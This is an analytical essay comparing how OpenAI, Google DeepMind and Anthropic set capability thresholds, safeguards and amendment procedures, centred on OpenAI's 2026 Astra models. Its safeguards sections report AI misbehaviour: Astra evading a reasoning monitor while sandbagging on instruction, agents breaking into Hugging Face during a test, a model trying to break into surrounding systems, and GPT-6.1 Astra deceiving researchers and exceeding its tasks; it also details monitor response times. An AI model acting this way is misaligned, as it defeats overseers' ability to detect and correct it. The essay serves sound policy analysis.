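A company that tests a model for a risk has to decide which result would call for stronger safeguards. Most frameworks do this with capability thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) criticizes companies for setting these thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. Companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders have trouble verifying whether a model has crossed a threshold.

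The companies' thresholds measure different things. OpenAI mostly bases its thresholds on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind considers how much harm the model would add. xAI and Magic have used scores on public tests. Anthropic judges automated AI research partly by how fast AI is progressing. The choice of measure affects what counts as evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, and who can check that evidence.

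### What a model can do

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each risk it tracks. It rates a model High in cybersecurity if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. A model could do this by automating either whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

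These descriptions don't depend on who will use the model or how many attacks will follow, so testers can learn a lot about whether a model meets them by testing the model alone. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model tries to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on such an exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later.

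OpenAI also uses expert assessments, which can test for capabilities much closer to those the threshold describes. Before OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical, experts tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model combined unknown flaws to escape the browser's sandbox, the sealed-off area where web pages run. It also turned an ordinary user account into one with full control of the machine. The threshold requires "many" systems, but OpenAI's published examples cover only a handful, so the company still had to generalise from them.

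OpenAI sees all of this evidence and chooses how much of it to publish. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the tests for High and Critical biology, Critical cybersecurity and High self-improvement. A few outsiders see more than the public does. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release in November 2026. One version had no biological safeguards, so the testers could measure the model's underlying ability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological capability. SecureBio could publish that finding, but OpenAI decided the model's rating.

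### How much harm a model adds

Google DeepMind sets its cyber threshold at the point where a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion loss counts as $100 million.

This approach is appealing because it focuses on harm, which the threshold is supposed to prevent. A mediocre model that made a common type of attack ten times cheaper could add more harm than a model that performs a brilliant attack every likely victim can block.

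But tests of the model can't show how many criminals will use it, how well their victims will defend themselves, or how much each successful attack will cost. Even the present level of harm is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Google DeepMind also gives no figure for "severe", so two careful analysts with the same test results could reach opposite conclusions.

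Google DeepMind tests for the abilities an attacker would need. It runs "early warning evaluations" on specific threat scenarios and tries to give the model the extra tools and computing power that a real user might add. It also sets an alert threshold, which should flag a model that might reach the real threshold before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the real one.

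If Google DeepMind decides that a model is still far from a dangerous capability and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold. That makes sense if the original test turned out to be too easy. But the framework gives no figures for these thresholds, so an outsider who learnt that one had changed could not tell whether the company had corrected a flawed test or lowered its standards.

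Google DeepMind says it aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical threshold and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Under that promise, a company that believes its safeguards are working would have nothing to report, even though outsiders might most want to see the evidence for that belief in this situation.

### One hacking model under three frameworks

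Suppose a company builds a model called Kestrel. Given the name of a medium-sized business, Kestrel breaks into the business's network, copies its files and encrypts the originals for ransom, without any human help. In tests, it succeeds against six of ten practice networks, all with up-to-date software and active monitoring.

Kestrel would meet OpenAI's High level because it automates an entire operation against reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI would have to decide whether six successes in ten were enough, but it would not need to predict who would use the model.

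Google DeepMind would have to predict how much additional harm Kestrel would cause. Suppose criminals used Kestrel to attempt 1,000 extra attacks a year, one in five succeeded against real defenders, and each success cost the victim $2 million. The additional expected harm would be $400 million a year. If the criminals attempted only 50 extra attacks because they had trouble collecting ransoms, it would be $20 million. The harm differs by a factor of 20 even though Kestrel's abilities are the same in both cases, and nobody outside Google DeepMind knows whether either figure counts as severe.

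Anterola and colleagues likewise conclude that a model can reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. But they think the two companies have roughly the same harm in mind, and they later use a model of expected harm to translate between such thresholds.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy, from February 2026, had no cyber threshold for Kestrel to meet. Version 2.2 had included a category for the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but Anthropic said then that the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0 without having settled either.

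Anthropic has not restored the cyber threshold in later versions of its voluntary policy, including version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and which the company's policy page still listed as current in mid-November. Anthropic has continued to test its models' hacking abilities, but only its compliance framework covers cyberattacks, so an outsider can't use the voluntary policy to argue that a model like Kestrel has crossed a cyber threshold.

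OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity has no equivalent in Google DeepMind's or Anthropic's framework. So when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached it, outsiders could not ask the other two companies whether any of their models had reached an equivalent level.

### A score on a public test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a company can use a score as its threshold. In August 2025, xAI said it would release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise appear to believe. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, set its threshold at 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. If one of its models scored higher, Magic would have to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before releasing the model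 or developing it much further.

These thresholds are the easiest for outsiders to check, because anyone with access to the model can run the same questions and compare the result with the company's number. Testers don't need to argue over whether a target was "reasonably hardened" or a harm "severe", though they can still disagree about which prompts and tools to allow.

A numerical threshold may have little to do with danger. A programming score alone is weak evidence of whether a model could help with a weapon, although Magic sensibly used it only to decide when to start looking for dangerous capabilities. xAI's limit would have allowed the release of a model that was dishonest 49% of the time.

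Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once the questions and answers are online, a new model may have been trained on them, and scores near 100 percent can't distinguish a good model from a better one. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have been trained on the material, so it built an internal version from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. That version probably gave better evidence of what Astra could do, but outsiders can't rerun it.

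### How fast AI is progressing

Automated AI research could lead to various kinds of harm, because a company that improves its models much faster than before may reach other dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic therefore says a model crosses its threshold for automated research if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

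Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as at least double the normal rate of progress. In its example, a developer normally triples its computing power in a year and learns to use that power three times as efficiently, which makes its training nine times as effective. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

Anthropic added this explanation because its earlier wording was ambiguous. Version 3.0 referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that a reader could take this to mean either that AI capabilities as a whole were advancing twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive.

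The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose AI tools double the output of the researchers in Anthropic's example, and that this doubles their progress on efficiency, from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 9. Computing power still grows by a factor of 3, because the tools don't speed up the construction of data centres. The combined gain is a factor of 27, well short of the required 81. The threshold would be met if it referred to productivity, but not if it referred to capabilities. The real gap might well be wider, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double their progress.

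Anthropic chose the capabilities reading, which is harder to meet, and said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. The company may always have meant this reading, but during the five weeks version 3.0 was in force, an employee who thought a model had crossed the threshold and an executive who disagreed could both have cited the same phrase. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of Anthropic's staff, makes the judgement calls about what the policy means.

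In version 3.4, released in July, Anthropic says AI would not cross the threshold merely by keeping progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3 without AI tools, perhaps because computing power had become scarce, and the tools kept it at 9. AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, since two threefold gains make a ninefold gain, but the overall pace would not have changed. Anthropic excludes this case because a steady pace may simply continue, whereas the company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

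Anthropic needs years of records to determine whether a model has crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research. It compares the current pace of progress with the rate it would have expected and with the fastest pace it observed over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much to the research. It must then judge how much of any acceleration came from automation and how much from extra staff or computing power. Outsiders can follow the models a company releases but generally can't see its unreleased models or how it divides its computing power among experiments.

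Anthropic publishes its reasoning in redacted risk reports and gives at least 200 employees the full text. It must have an outside reviewer examine a heavily redacted report only if it has concluded that a model covered by the report crosses this threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that no model does, the rule doesn't require a review, although the trust that elects some of its directors could request one.

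### The current wording compared

The table summarises the thresholds in the three companies' main frameworks. OpenAI's are from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version, but in September the company was still using the 2025 definition of Critical for cybersecurity.

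| Risk | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No threshold | **High:** automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. **Critical:** exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
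| Biological weapons | **Known weapons:** significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use them. **New weapons:** replaces the scarce experts a well-funded team would need | **High:** gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a threat without human help | **Critical level:** helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale. **Tracked level:** creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
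| Automated AI research | Could replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | **High:** equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. **Critical:** a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | **Acceleration:** AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". **Automation:** can fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |

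The companies' thresholds are most alike for biological weapons. All three companies are concerned about people who have some technical ability but could not make a weapon on their own. But OpenAI's High level refers only to creating a known threat, while Anthropic's threshold for known weapons also requires help with using a weapon that has serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that helped a chemistry graduate make a small amount of a known toxin might reach OpenAI's level without reaching Anthropic's.

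The top levels also differ. If a model connected to laboratory equipment could produce a known, legally restricted virus without human involvement, it would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, which explicitly includes such automation. It would probably meet only Anthropic's lower threshold, because the virus is not new. Anthropic reserves its higher threshold for weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, and for models that could replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

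All of these biological thresholds measure how much a model helps compared with some baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's higher threshold gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example, and Google DeepMind assumes no generative AI. A fixed baseline counts the combined gains from successive models. If each company compared its new model only with last year's, each model might add too little to reach the threshold, even if together they had made a nearly impossible project easy.

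OpenAI's first threshold for automated research is much lower than its rivals'. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached it, but that GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, had not. The same model might cross no research threshold at Anthropic, because a model can be an excellent research assistant without doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, but it has not set any.

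At the upper levels, whether a model crosses a threshold could depend on cost. A model that could do all of a company's AI research for four times what the staff cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's, which requires costs to be approximately comparable. Google DeepMind's phrase "any team of researchers" is also ambiguous. It most naturally means that the model could replace whichever team one picked, but someone could read it to mean that replacing one team is enough.

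The companies would also notice an acceleration at different times. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies only after people have used the model to speed up AI development. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up must last for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, so it adds the superhuman research agent as an earlier sign. Anthropic can act on acceleration it expects but has not yet observed. If the danger is that models will improve faster than people can respond, waiting months for confirmation could use up much of the time available.

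### When a test can't rule a capability out

Failing an easy test is more informative than passing one, because a model needs simple laboratory skills to guide a novice to a weapon but also needs much else. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10 out of 100 models could guide a novice to a weapon. All 10 pass a laboratory quiz, and so do 54 of the 90 harmless models. Every model that fails is therefore harmless, but only 10 of the 64 that pass, or about 16 percent, are dangerous. If the harmless models improve until 81 of them pass, the quiz rules out only nine models, and the dangerous share of those that pass falls to about 11 percent.

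A model's failure on a test shows that it lacks a dangerous capability only if the testers drew out its best performance. OpenAI says that if it can't overcome sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), it will assume a conservative upper limit for what the model could do.

As models pass more of the simpler tests, companies lose their easiest way of showing that a model is safe. They can move to harder tests, such as trials with novices in a laboratory, but these take longer. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on a fixed list of tests, because fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and instead required a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. This puts the burden of proof on those who claim a model is safe, but they work for the same company as those who assess the argument.

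Companies increasingly restrict a model when they are unsure whether it is dangerous, because they would lose some sales by restricting a harmless model but could get people killed by releasing a dangerous one. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and by 1 September it had concluded that the model met the threshold.

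Anthropic responded to similar doubt differently. In February 2026, it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automated research then in force. But it said that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Rather than treat the model as having crossed, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had already promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

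That precaution was substantial and covered much of what crossing the threshold would have required. But the rule depended on Anthropic determining that a model had crossed the threshold, and the current rule does too. If the company remains unsure, an outsider can't show that it has broken the rule. A commitment to act whenever the company can't rule out a capability would be stricter, but the company would still decide how much doubt was enough.

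## What a company must do when a model crosses a threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets requirements for models at both of its capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must keep a model rated High secure during development, and before deploying it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical also needs sufficient safeguards during development. The table lists OpenAI's specific requirements for each risk.

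| Risk | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High-standard security, and High-standard safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
| Cyberattack | The same, plus High-standard safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for large-scale internal deployment | The same |
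| AI self-improvement | High-standard security | The same |

The table sets few requirements for a model that reaches High only in self-improvement. The model would need strong protection against theft, but the table lists no specific safeguard against it tampering with the research it is doing.

The "halt" in the Critical column requires OpenAI to stop only until it has specified a Critical standard, and writing a standard could take much less time than building safeguards that meet it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not written one. The framework's appendix gives examples only for High, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

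OpenAI's staff compile a Safeguards Report to argue that safeguards are sufficient. It covers the ways the model could contribute to severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. For misuse, the staff can argue that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a model that might misbehave on its own, they can argue, for example, that it reliably follows instructions, that overseers will stop it, or that it can't reach anything it could damage. OpenAI suggests tests for these claims, such as training a deliberately hostile agent and checking whether the monitors notice. But the framework doesn't set pass marks, leaving OpenAI to choose them for each deployment.

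### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads the report. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or their designee, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members, can accept any remaining risk, and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board "may" reverse them.

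If the advisory group concludes that Kestrel, the fictional hacking model that meets OpenAI's High level, needs another month of work and the chief executive releases it anyway, employees could request a summary of the group's recommendation and report a suspected violation. The board could order the model's withdrawal. The chief executive would clearly breach the framework by, for example, releasing Kestrel without a Safeguards Report or while admitting that the safeguards were inadequate, but not merely by disagreeing with the group.

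Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer about who decides. When the company revised it in September 2025, it said its assessments would include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" and that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold (Google DeepMind, 2025). So someone at the company has to find the risk acceptable, but, as the GovAI commentary objected, the framework doesn't specify who can block a deployment. The company hedges its other promises about that decision with "may", "aims" and "as needed".

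Anthropic's firmest duties under its current voluntary policy are to publish risk reports and a roadmap of its planned safety work. These duties are easier to check than OpenAI's duty to make safeguards sufficient, because outsiders can see whether a report has been published. They are weaker in another way, because the company still decides whether to release a model. The policy sometimes requires an outside review, but not the reviewer's approval. The roadmap lists the safeguards Anthropic intends to build, but does not by itself prevent the company from releasing a model before those safeguards are ready.

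### Astra from first warning to release

OpenAI had already slowed some of its work before it suspected that Astra was Critical. In the summer of 2026, AI agents running on an unreleased model other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test at OpenAI. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let the work resume case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. The pause included some of Astra's training.

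On the night of 6 August, OpenAI's staff concluded from new test results that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and OpenAI announced this the next day. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also said government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

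By 18 August the two-week pause had ended, but the largest planned training run and a significant number of smaller jobs were still on hold. OpenAI said its new monitoring system uses detectors to inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). The detectors pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

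A response could therefore take about an hour. That might be fast enough to stop an attack like the one Astra carried out in a supervised test, which took 29 hours to break through a browser's defences, but it would be too slow to stop a model from deleting a database. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place. On 1 September, it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were already sufficient for release. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company declined that day to give a specific time frame for launch. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

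### The safeguards at launch

OpenAI released Astra to the general public but limited access to its hacking abilities. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and used separate classifiers to block any harmful answers it still produced. It reserved advanced security work for vetted users through a programme called Daybreak Blue, which began with a small group of testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests asking for a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks under ordinary access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue.

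OpenAI also extended its misalignment monitoring to customers, so that the system could stop an agent that seemed to be exceeding its instructions. For some requests through OpenAI's programming interface, however, the monitor could send an alert but couldn't automatically pause the conversation.

Some of the evidence for these safeguards was good. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of adversarial hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could try ten different tricks, each with an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one would work about six times in ten. But the test left out the classifiers and used prompts that OpenAI had designed to be difficult. Four private firms tested the model with its other safeguards and found no jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's refusals) serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

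The evidence that OpenAI could catch a misbehaving Astra was weaker. When researchers told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning flagged fewer than 11 percent of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong. The same monitor had caught GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it could do so.

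OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed the problem on the day of release. OpenAI argued that Astra had mostly evaded monitors when researchers told it to, and that it respected safety restrictions more reliably than its predecessor. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes Astra is well aligned, which is what the monitors are there to check. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

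OpenAI based the system card's account of the safeguards on a fuller internal report. It wrote that this report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. The group and leadership probably agreed, but the group's recommendation isn't clear from that statement.

### What the framework required

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) is partly right that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown in August. The framework calls for additional safeguards while OpenAI develops any model that has reached Critical or that it forecasts will reach it, so the company could not have carried on as before once it had serious doubts about Astra. It also had to assess the safeguards before release and publish information about them afterwards.

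The framework did not determine how strong the additional safeguards had to be or how long OpenAI had to wait for them. Several of the most striking measures also went beyond the framework or had another cause. The two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI promises in the framework to publish information about "major deployments", so the framework did not require its 7 August announcement of doubts about an unreleased model.

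OpenAI also had some room to argue that Astra was not Critical. Irregular, an outside security firm, saw the model find serious new flaws in real software but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have given that result more weight, but its own experts did see such attacks, and the company accepted the Critical rating and the restrictions that came with it.

Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt is harder to settle. It never stopped all work on Astra, and some training and evaluation continued in August under the new controls while OpenAI was still defining and introducing its security requirements. If the duty to halt began when Astra acquired the capability, OpenAI may have broken it, because there is little sign that a Critical standard existed on 7 August. If the duty began with the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI could answer that it had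 specified the necessary safeguards by then. OpenAI had also already restarted the large run, so there was no major pause left for the designation to trigger.

The second reading is more convenient for OpenAI, but it has an obvious weakness: a company could delay the duty by delaying the designation. Still, the framework's wording doesn't exclude this reading. The framework also doesn't require OpenAI to publish a Critical standard. The closest thing to one is in the 1 September announcement, where OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing certain attacks and "rapidly detect and contain" dangerous actions by the model itself. These goals don't include a measure of how robust the prevention or how rapid the response must be.

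OpenAI also did not update the framework before reaching Critical. It had said it expected to do so but had not promised to. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that a rewrite was under way.

### The model OpenAI did not release

Less than four weeks after launching Astra, OpenAI shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Ray (2026) reported the company's confirmation on 28 September in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. But in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

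The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for deceptive behaviour, so it applies to these faults in the model's behaviour only indirectly. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, OpenAI would have needed convincing safeguards against misalignment, and the framework treats deception as evidence that a model is not well aligned. But OpenAI does not always have to show good alignment. It can argue instead that its monitors would catch the model or that restricted access would keep it from doing damage. OpenAI could probably have written a case for release that fitted the framework's wording, but it decided not to release the model.

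OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that its internal process can stop a product, because the launch was only weeks away. But the loss was limited, since OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Outsiders also can't tell how far short GPT-6.1 Astra fell, because no published limit defines the "bar" it failed to meet.

On the day the news broke, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This stricter rule would make OpenAI's staff justify the training itself, long before any decision about release. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

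### Whether the framework guarantees anything

A year before Astra, Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined whether each provision of the Preparedness Framework requires, encourages, discourages or allows an action. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. One of their main reasons was that the framework lets the chief executive deploy dangerous models.

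Astra might look like a counterexample, because OpenAI cited its framework when it delayed parts of the model's development, spent heavily on monitoring and withheld the model's most dangerous abilities from most users. The framework also seems to have helped in practice, because defining Critical in advance gave OpenAI's staff a recognised reason to raise the alarm in August and a procedure to follow.

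But Coggins and colleagues were writing about what the framework guarantees, and a company can take precautions that its framework does not guarantee. A test of their conclusion needs a case in which OpenAI's leadership was less cautious. Suppose the chief executive had decided on 8 August that the safeguards built for GPT-5.6 Sol were good enough for Astra with a few additions, and had released it that week. The advisory group could have objected but could not have stopped the release. The board could have reversed the decision, but the framework would not have required it to. An outsider who thought the safeguards inadequate would have had to show, from a public summary of OpenAI's own report, that they did not "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Astra case does not refute their conclusion because, as far as outsiders know, leadership never tried to release the model against the group's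 advice.

Their conclusion is still a little too sweeping if it means that the framework requires nothing. Releasing a model with no capability tests, no Safeguards Report and no safeguards would plainly violate it, whatever the chief executive thought of the remaining risk. But the framework doesn't guarantee any particular level of protection. Leadership could remove even these minimum requirements before they became inconvenient, because it also has the final say over changes to the framework, subject to the same oversight by the board.

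## How companies rewrite their own frameworks

A company that writes its own framework can also rewrite it. Suppose Heron's developer has promised that an outside red team will spend four weeks trying to break every model's safeguards before release. The launch is nine days away and the red team hasn't started. If the company releases Heron on schedule, it breaks its promise, and the dates are enough to prove it. If the board first cuts the four weeks to one, the company can release Heron on the same day and comply in full.

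A company's power to amend its own framework weakens even a clearly worded commitment. But the company can't sensibly give that power up, because a test written in 2023 may reveal little about a model built in 2026. Outsiders can more reasonably ask for a procedure that makes changes visible and hard to rush.

### Who approves a change

Anthropic's voluntary policy sets out how the company can change it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust elects some of the directors but can't veto amendments. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog, but it doesn't have to give advance notice.

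A changelog is a company's summary of what it changed. A redline leaves less to the company's judgement because it marks every deleted and inserted word. Anthropic has published redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its policy, but lists none for version 3.0, which changed the most. The changelog entry for version 3.0 is two sentences and refers readers to a separate announcement. A redline of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable, but Anthropic could have matched each old commitment to its replacement.

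Small revisions also need careful reading. Anthropic's web page describes "two minor updates" in version 3.1, while the changelog lists three. The extra one concerns internal feedback on the company's risk reports. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would provide this feedback. By version 3.4, it promised only to ask for feedback and no longer said the reviewers would be separate from the authors.

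At OpenAI, leadership approves changes to the Preparedness Framework and the board oversees them. Google DeepMind lists the versions of its framework by date, so outsiders can compare the texts. None of the three companies needs an outsider's consent to change its voluntary framework. California's act requires companies to justify some changes, but only changes to the framework they use to comply with the act.

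### Anthropic's policy before 2026

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels required for more capable models. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of the later rewrite, reproduces the central promise that Anthropic would stop building more capable models, or hold back their release, if it could not keep up with the safeguards their level required. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

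By then Anthropic had already relaxed several of the requirements. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months. It also disclosed that it had not designed one set of tests to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for, and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic argued that quarterly deadlines had produced rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Both explanations are plausible, and a three-day delay probably harmed no one, but in each case the company loosened a requirement after missing it.

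In 2025 Anthropic twice changed its policy before a requirement could cause it problems. The policy had obliged Anthropic to define the tests for ASL-4 by the time it developed models that needed ASL-3. Anthropic dropped that obligation on 31 March 2025, calling it unnecessarily complex, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Six weeks later it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude threats from all sophisticated insiders, not only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that would-be weapon-makers were more likely to get help through a jailbreak than through a theft by one of its few employees with the necessary skill.

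Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month. It might have met the older requirements if it had kept them, but outsiders could no longer accuse it of missing them.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. The table compares the old and new policies, based mainly on Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund's analysis for GovAI.

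| Situation | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a more capable model | Pause training or deployment | Report the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it |
| Hostile states might steal a very capable model | Stronger security required at higher capability levels | Stronger security recommended to the whole industry |
| Anthropic plans safeguards for future models | Safety levels for two steps ahead, though largely undefined | Safeguards for the next step, plus a roadmap of non-binding goals |
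| A model can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Argue that safeguards have made the risk acceptable | No threshold at this level |

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every leading developer should do, and the two can differ widely. For AI that crosses the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither state-backed hackers nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep central records of all critical AI development, and publish its findings. An appendix adds a few promises that depend on what competitors do.

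Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. It also added a requirement to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. The roadmap sets goals with target dates, and the company will publicly grade itself on them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of these goals. One was to launch the security research projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects.

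Anthropic probably didn't devise the rewrite to help a particular model past the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, although the timing looks suspicious. On 10 February, the company said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached that threshold, and two weeks later the rewrite removed it. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that staff had been discussing a policy of this kind since at least January 2025. The rewrite did spare Anthropic from having to decide whether its next model had crossed the threshold.

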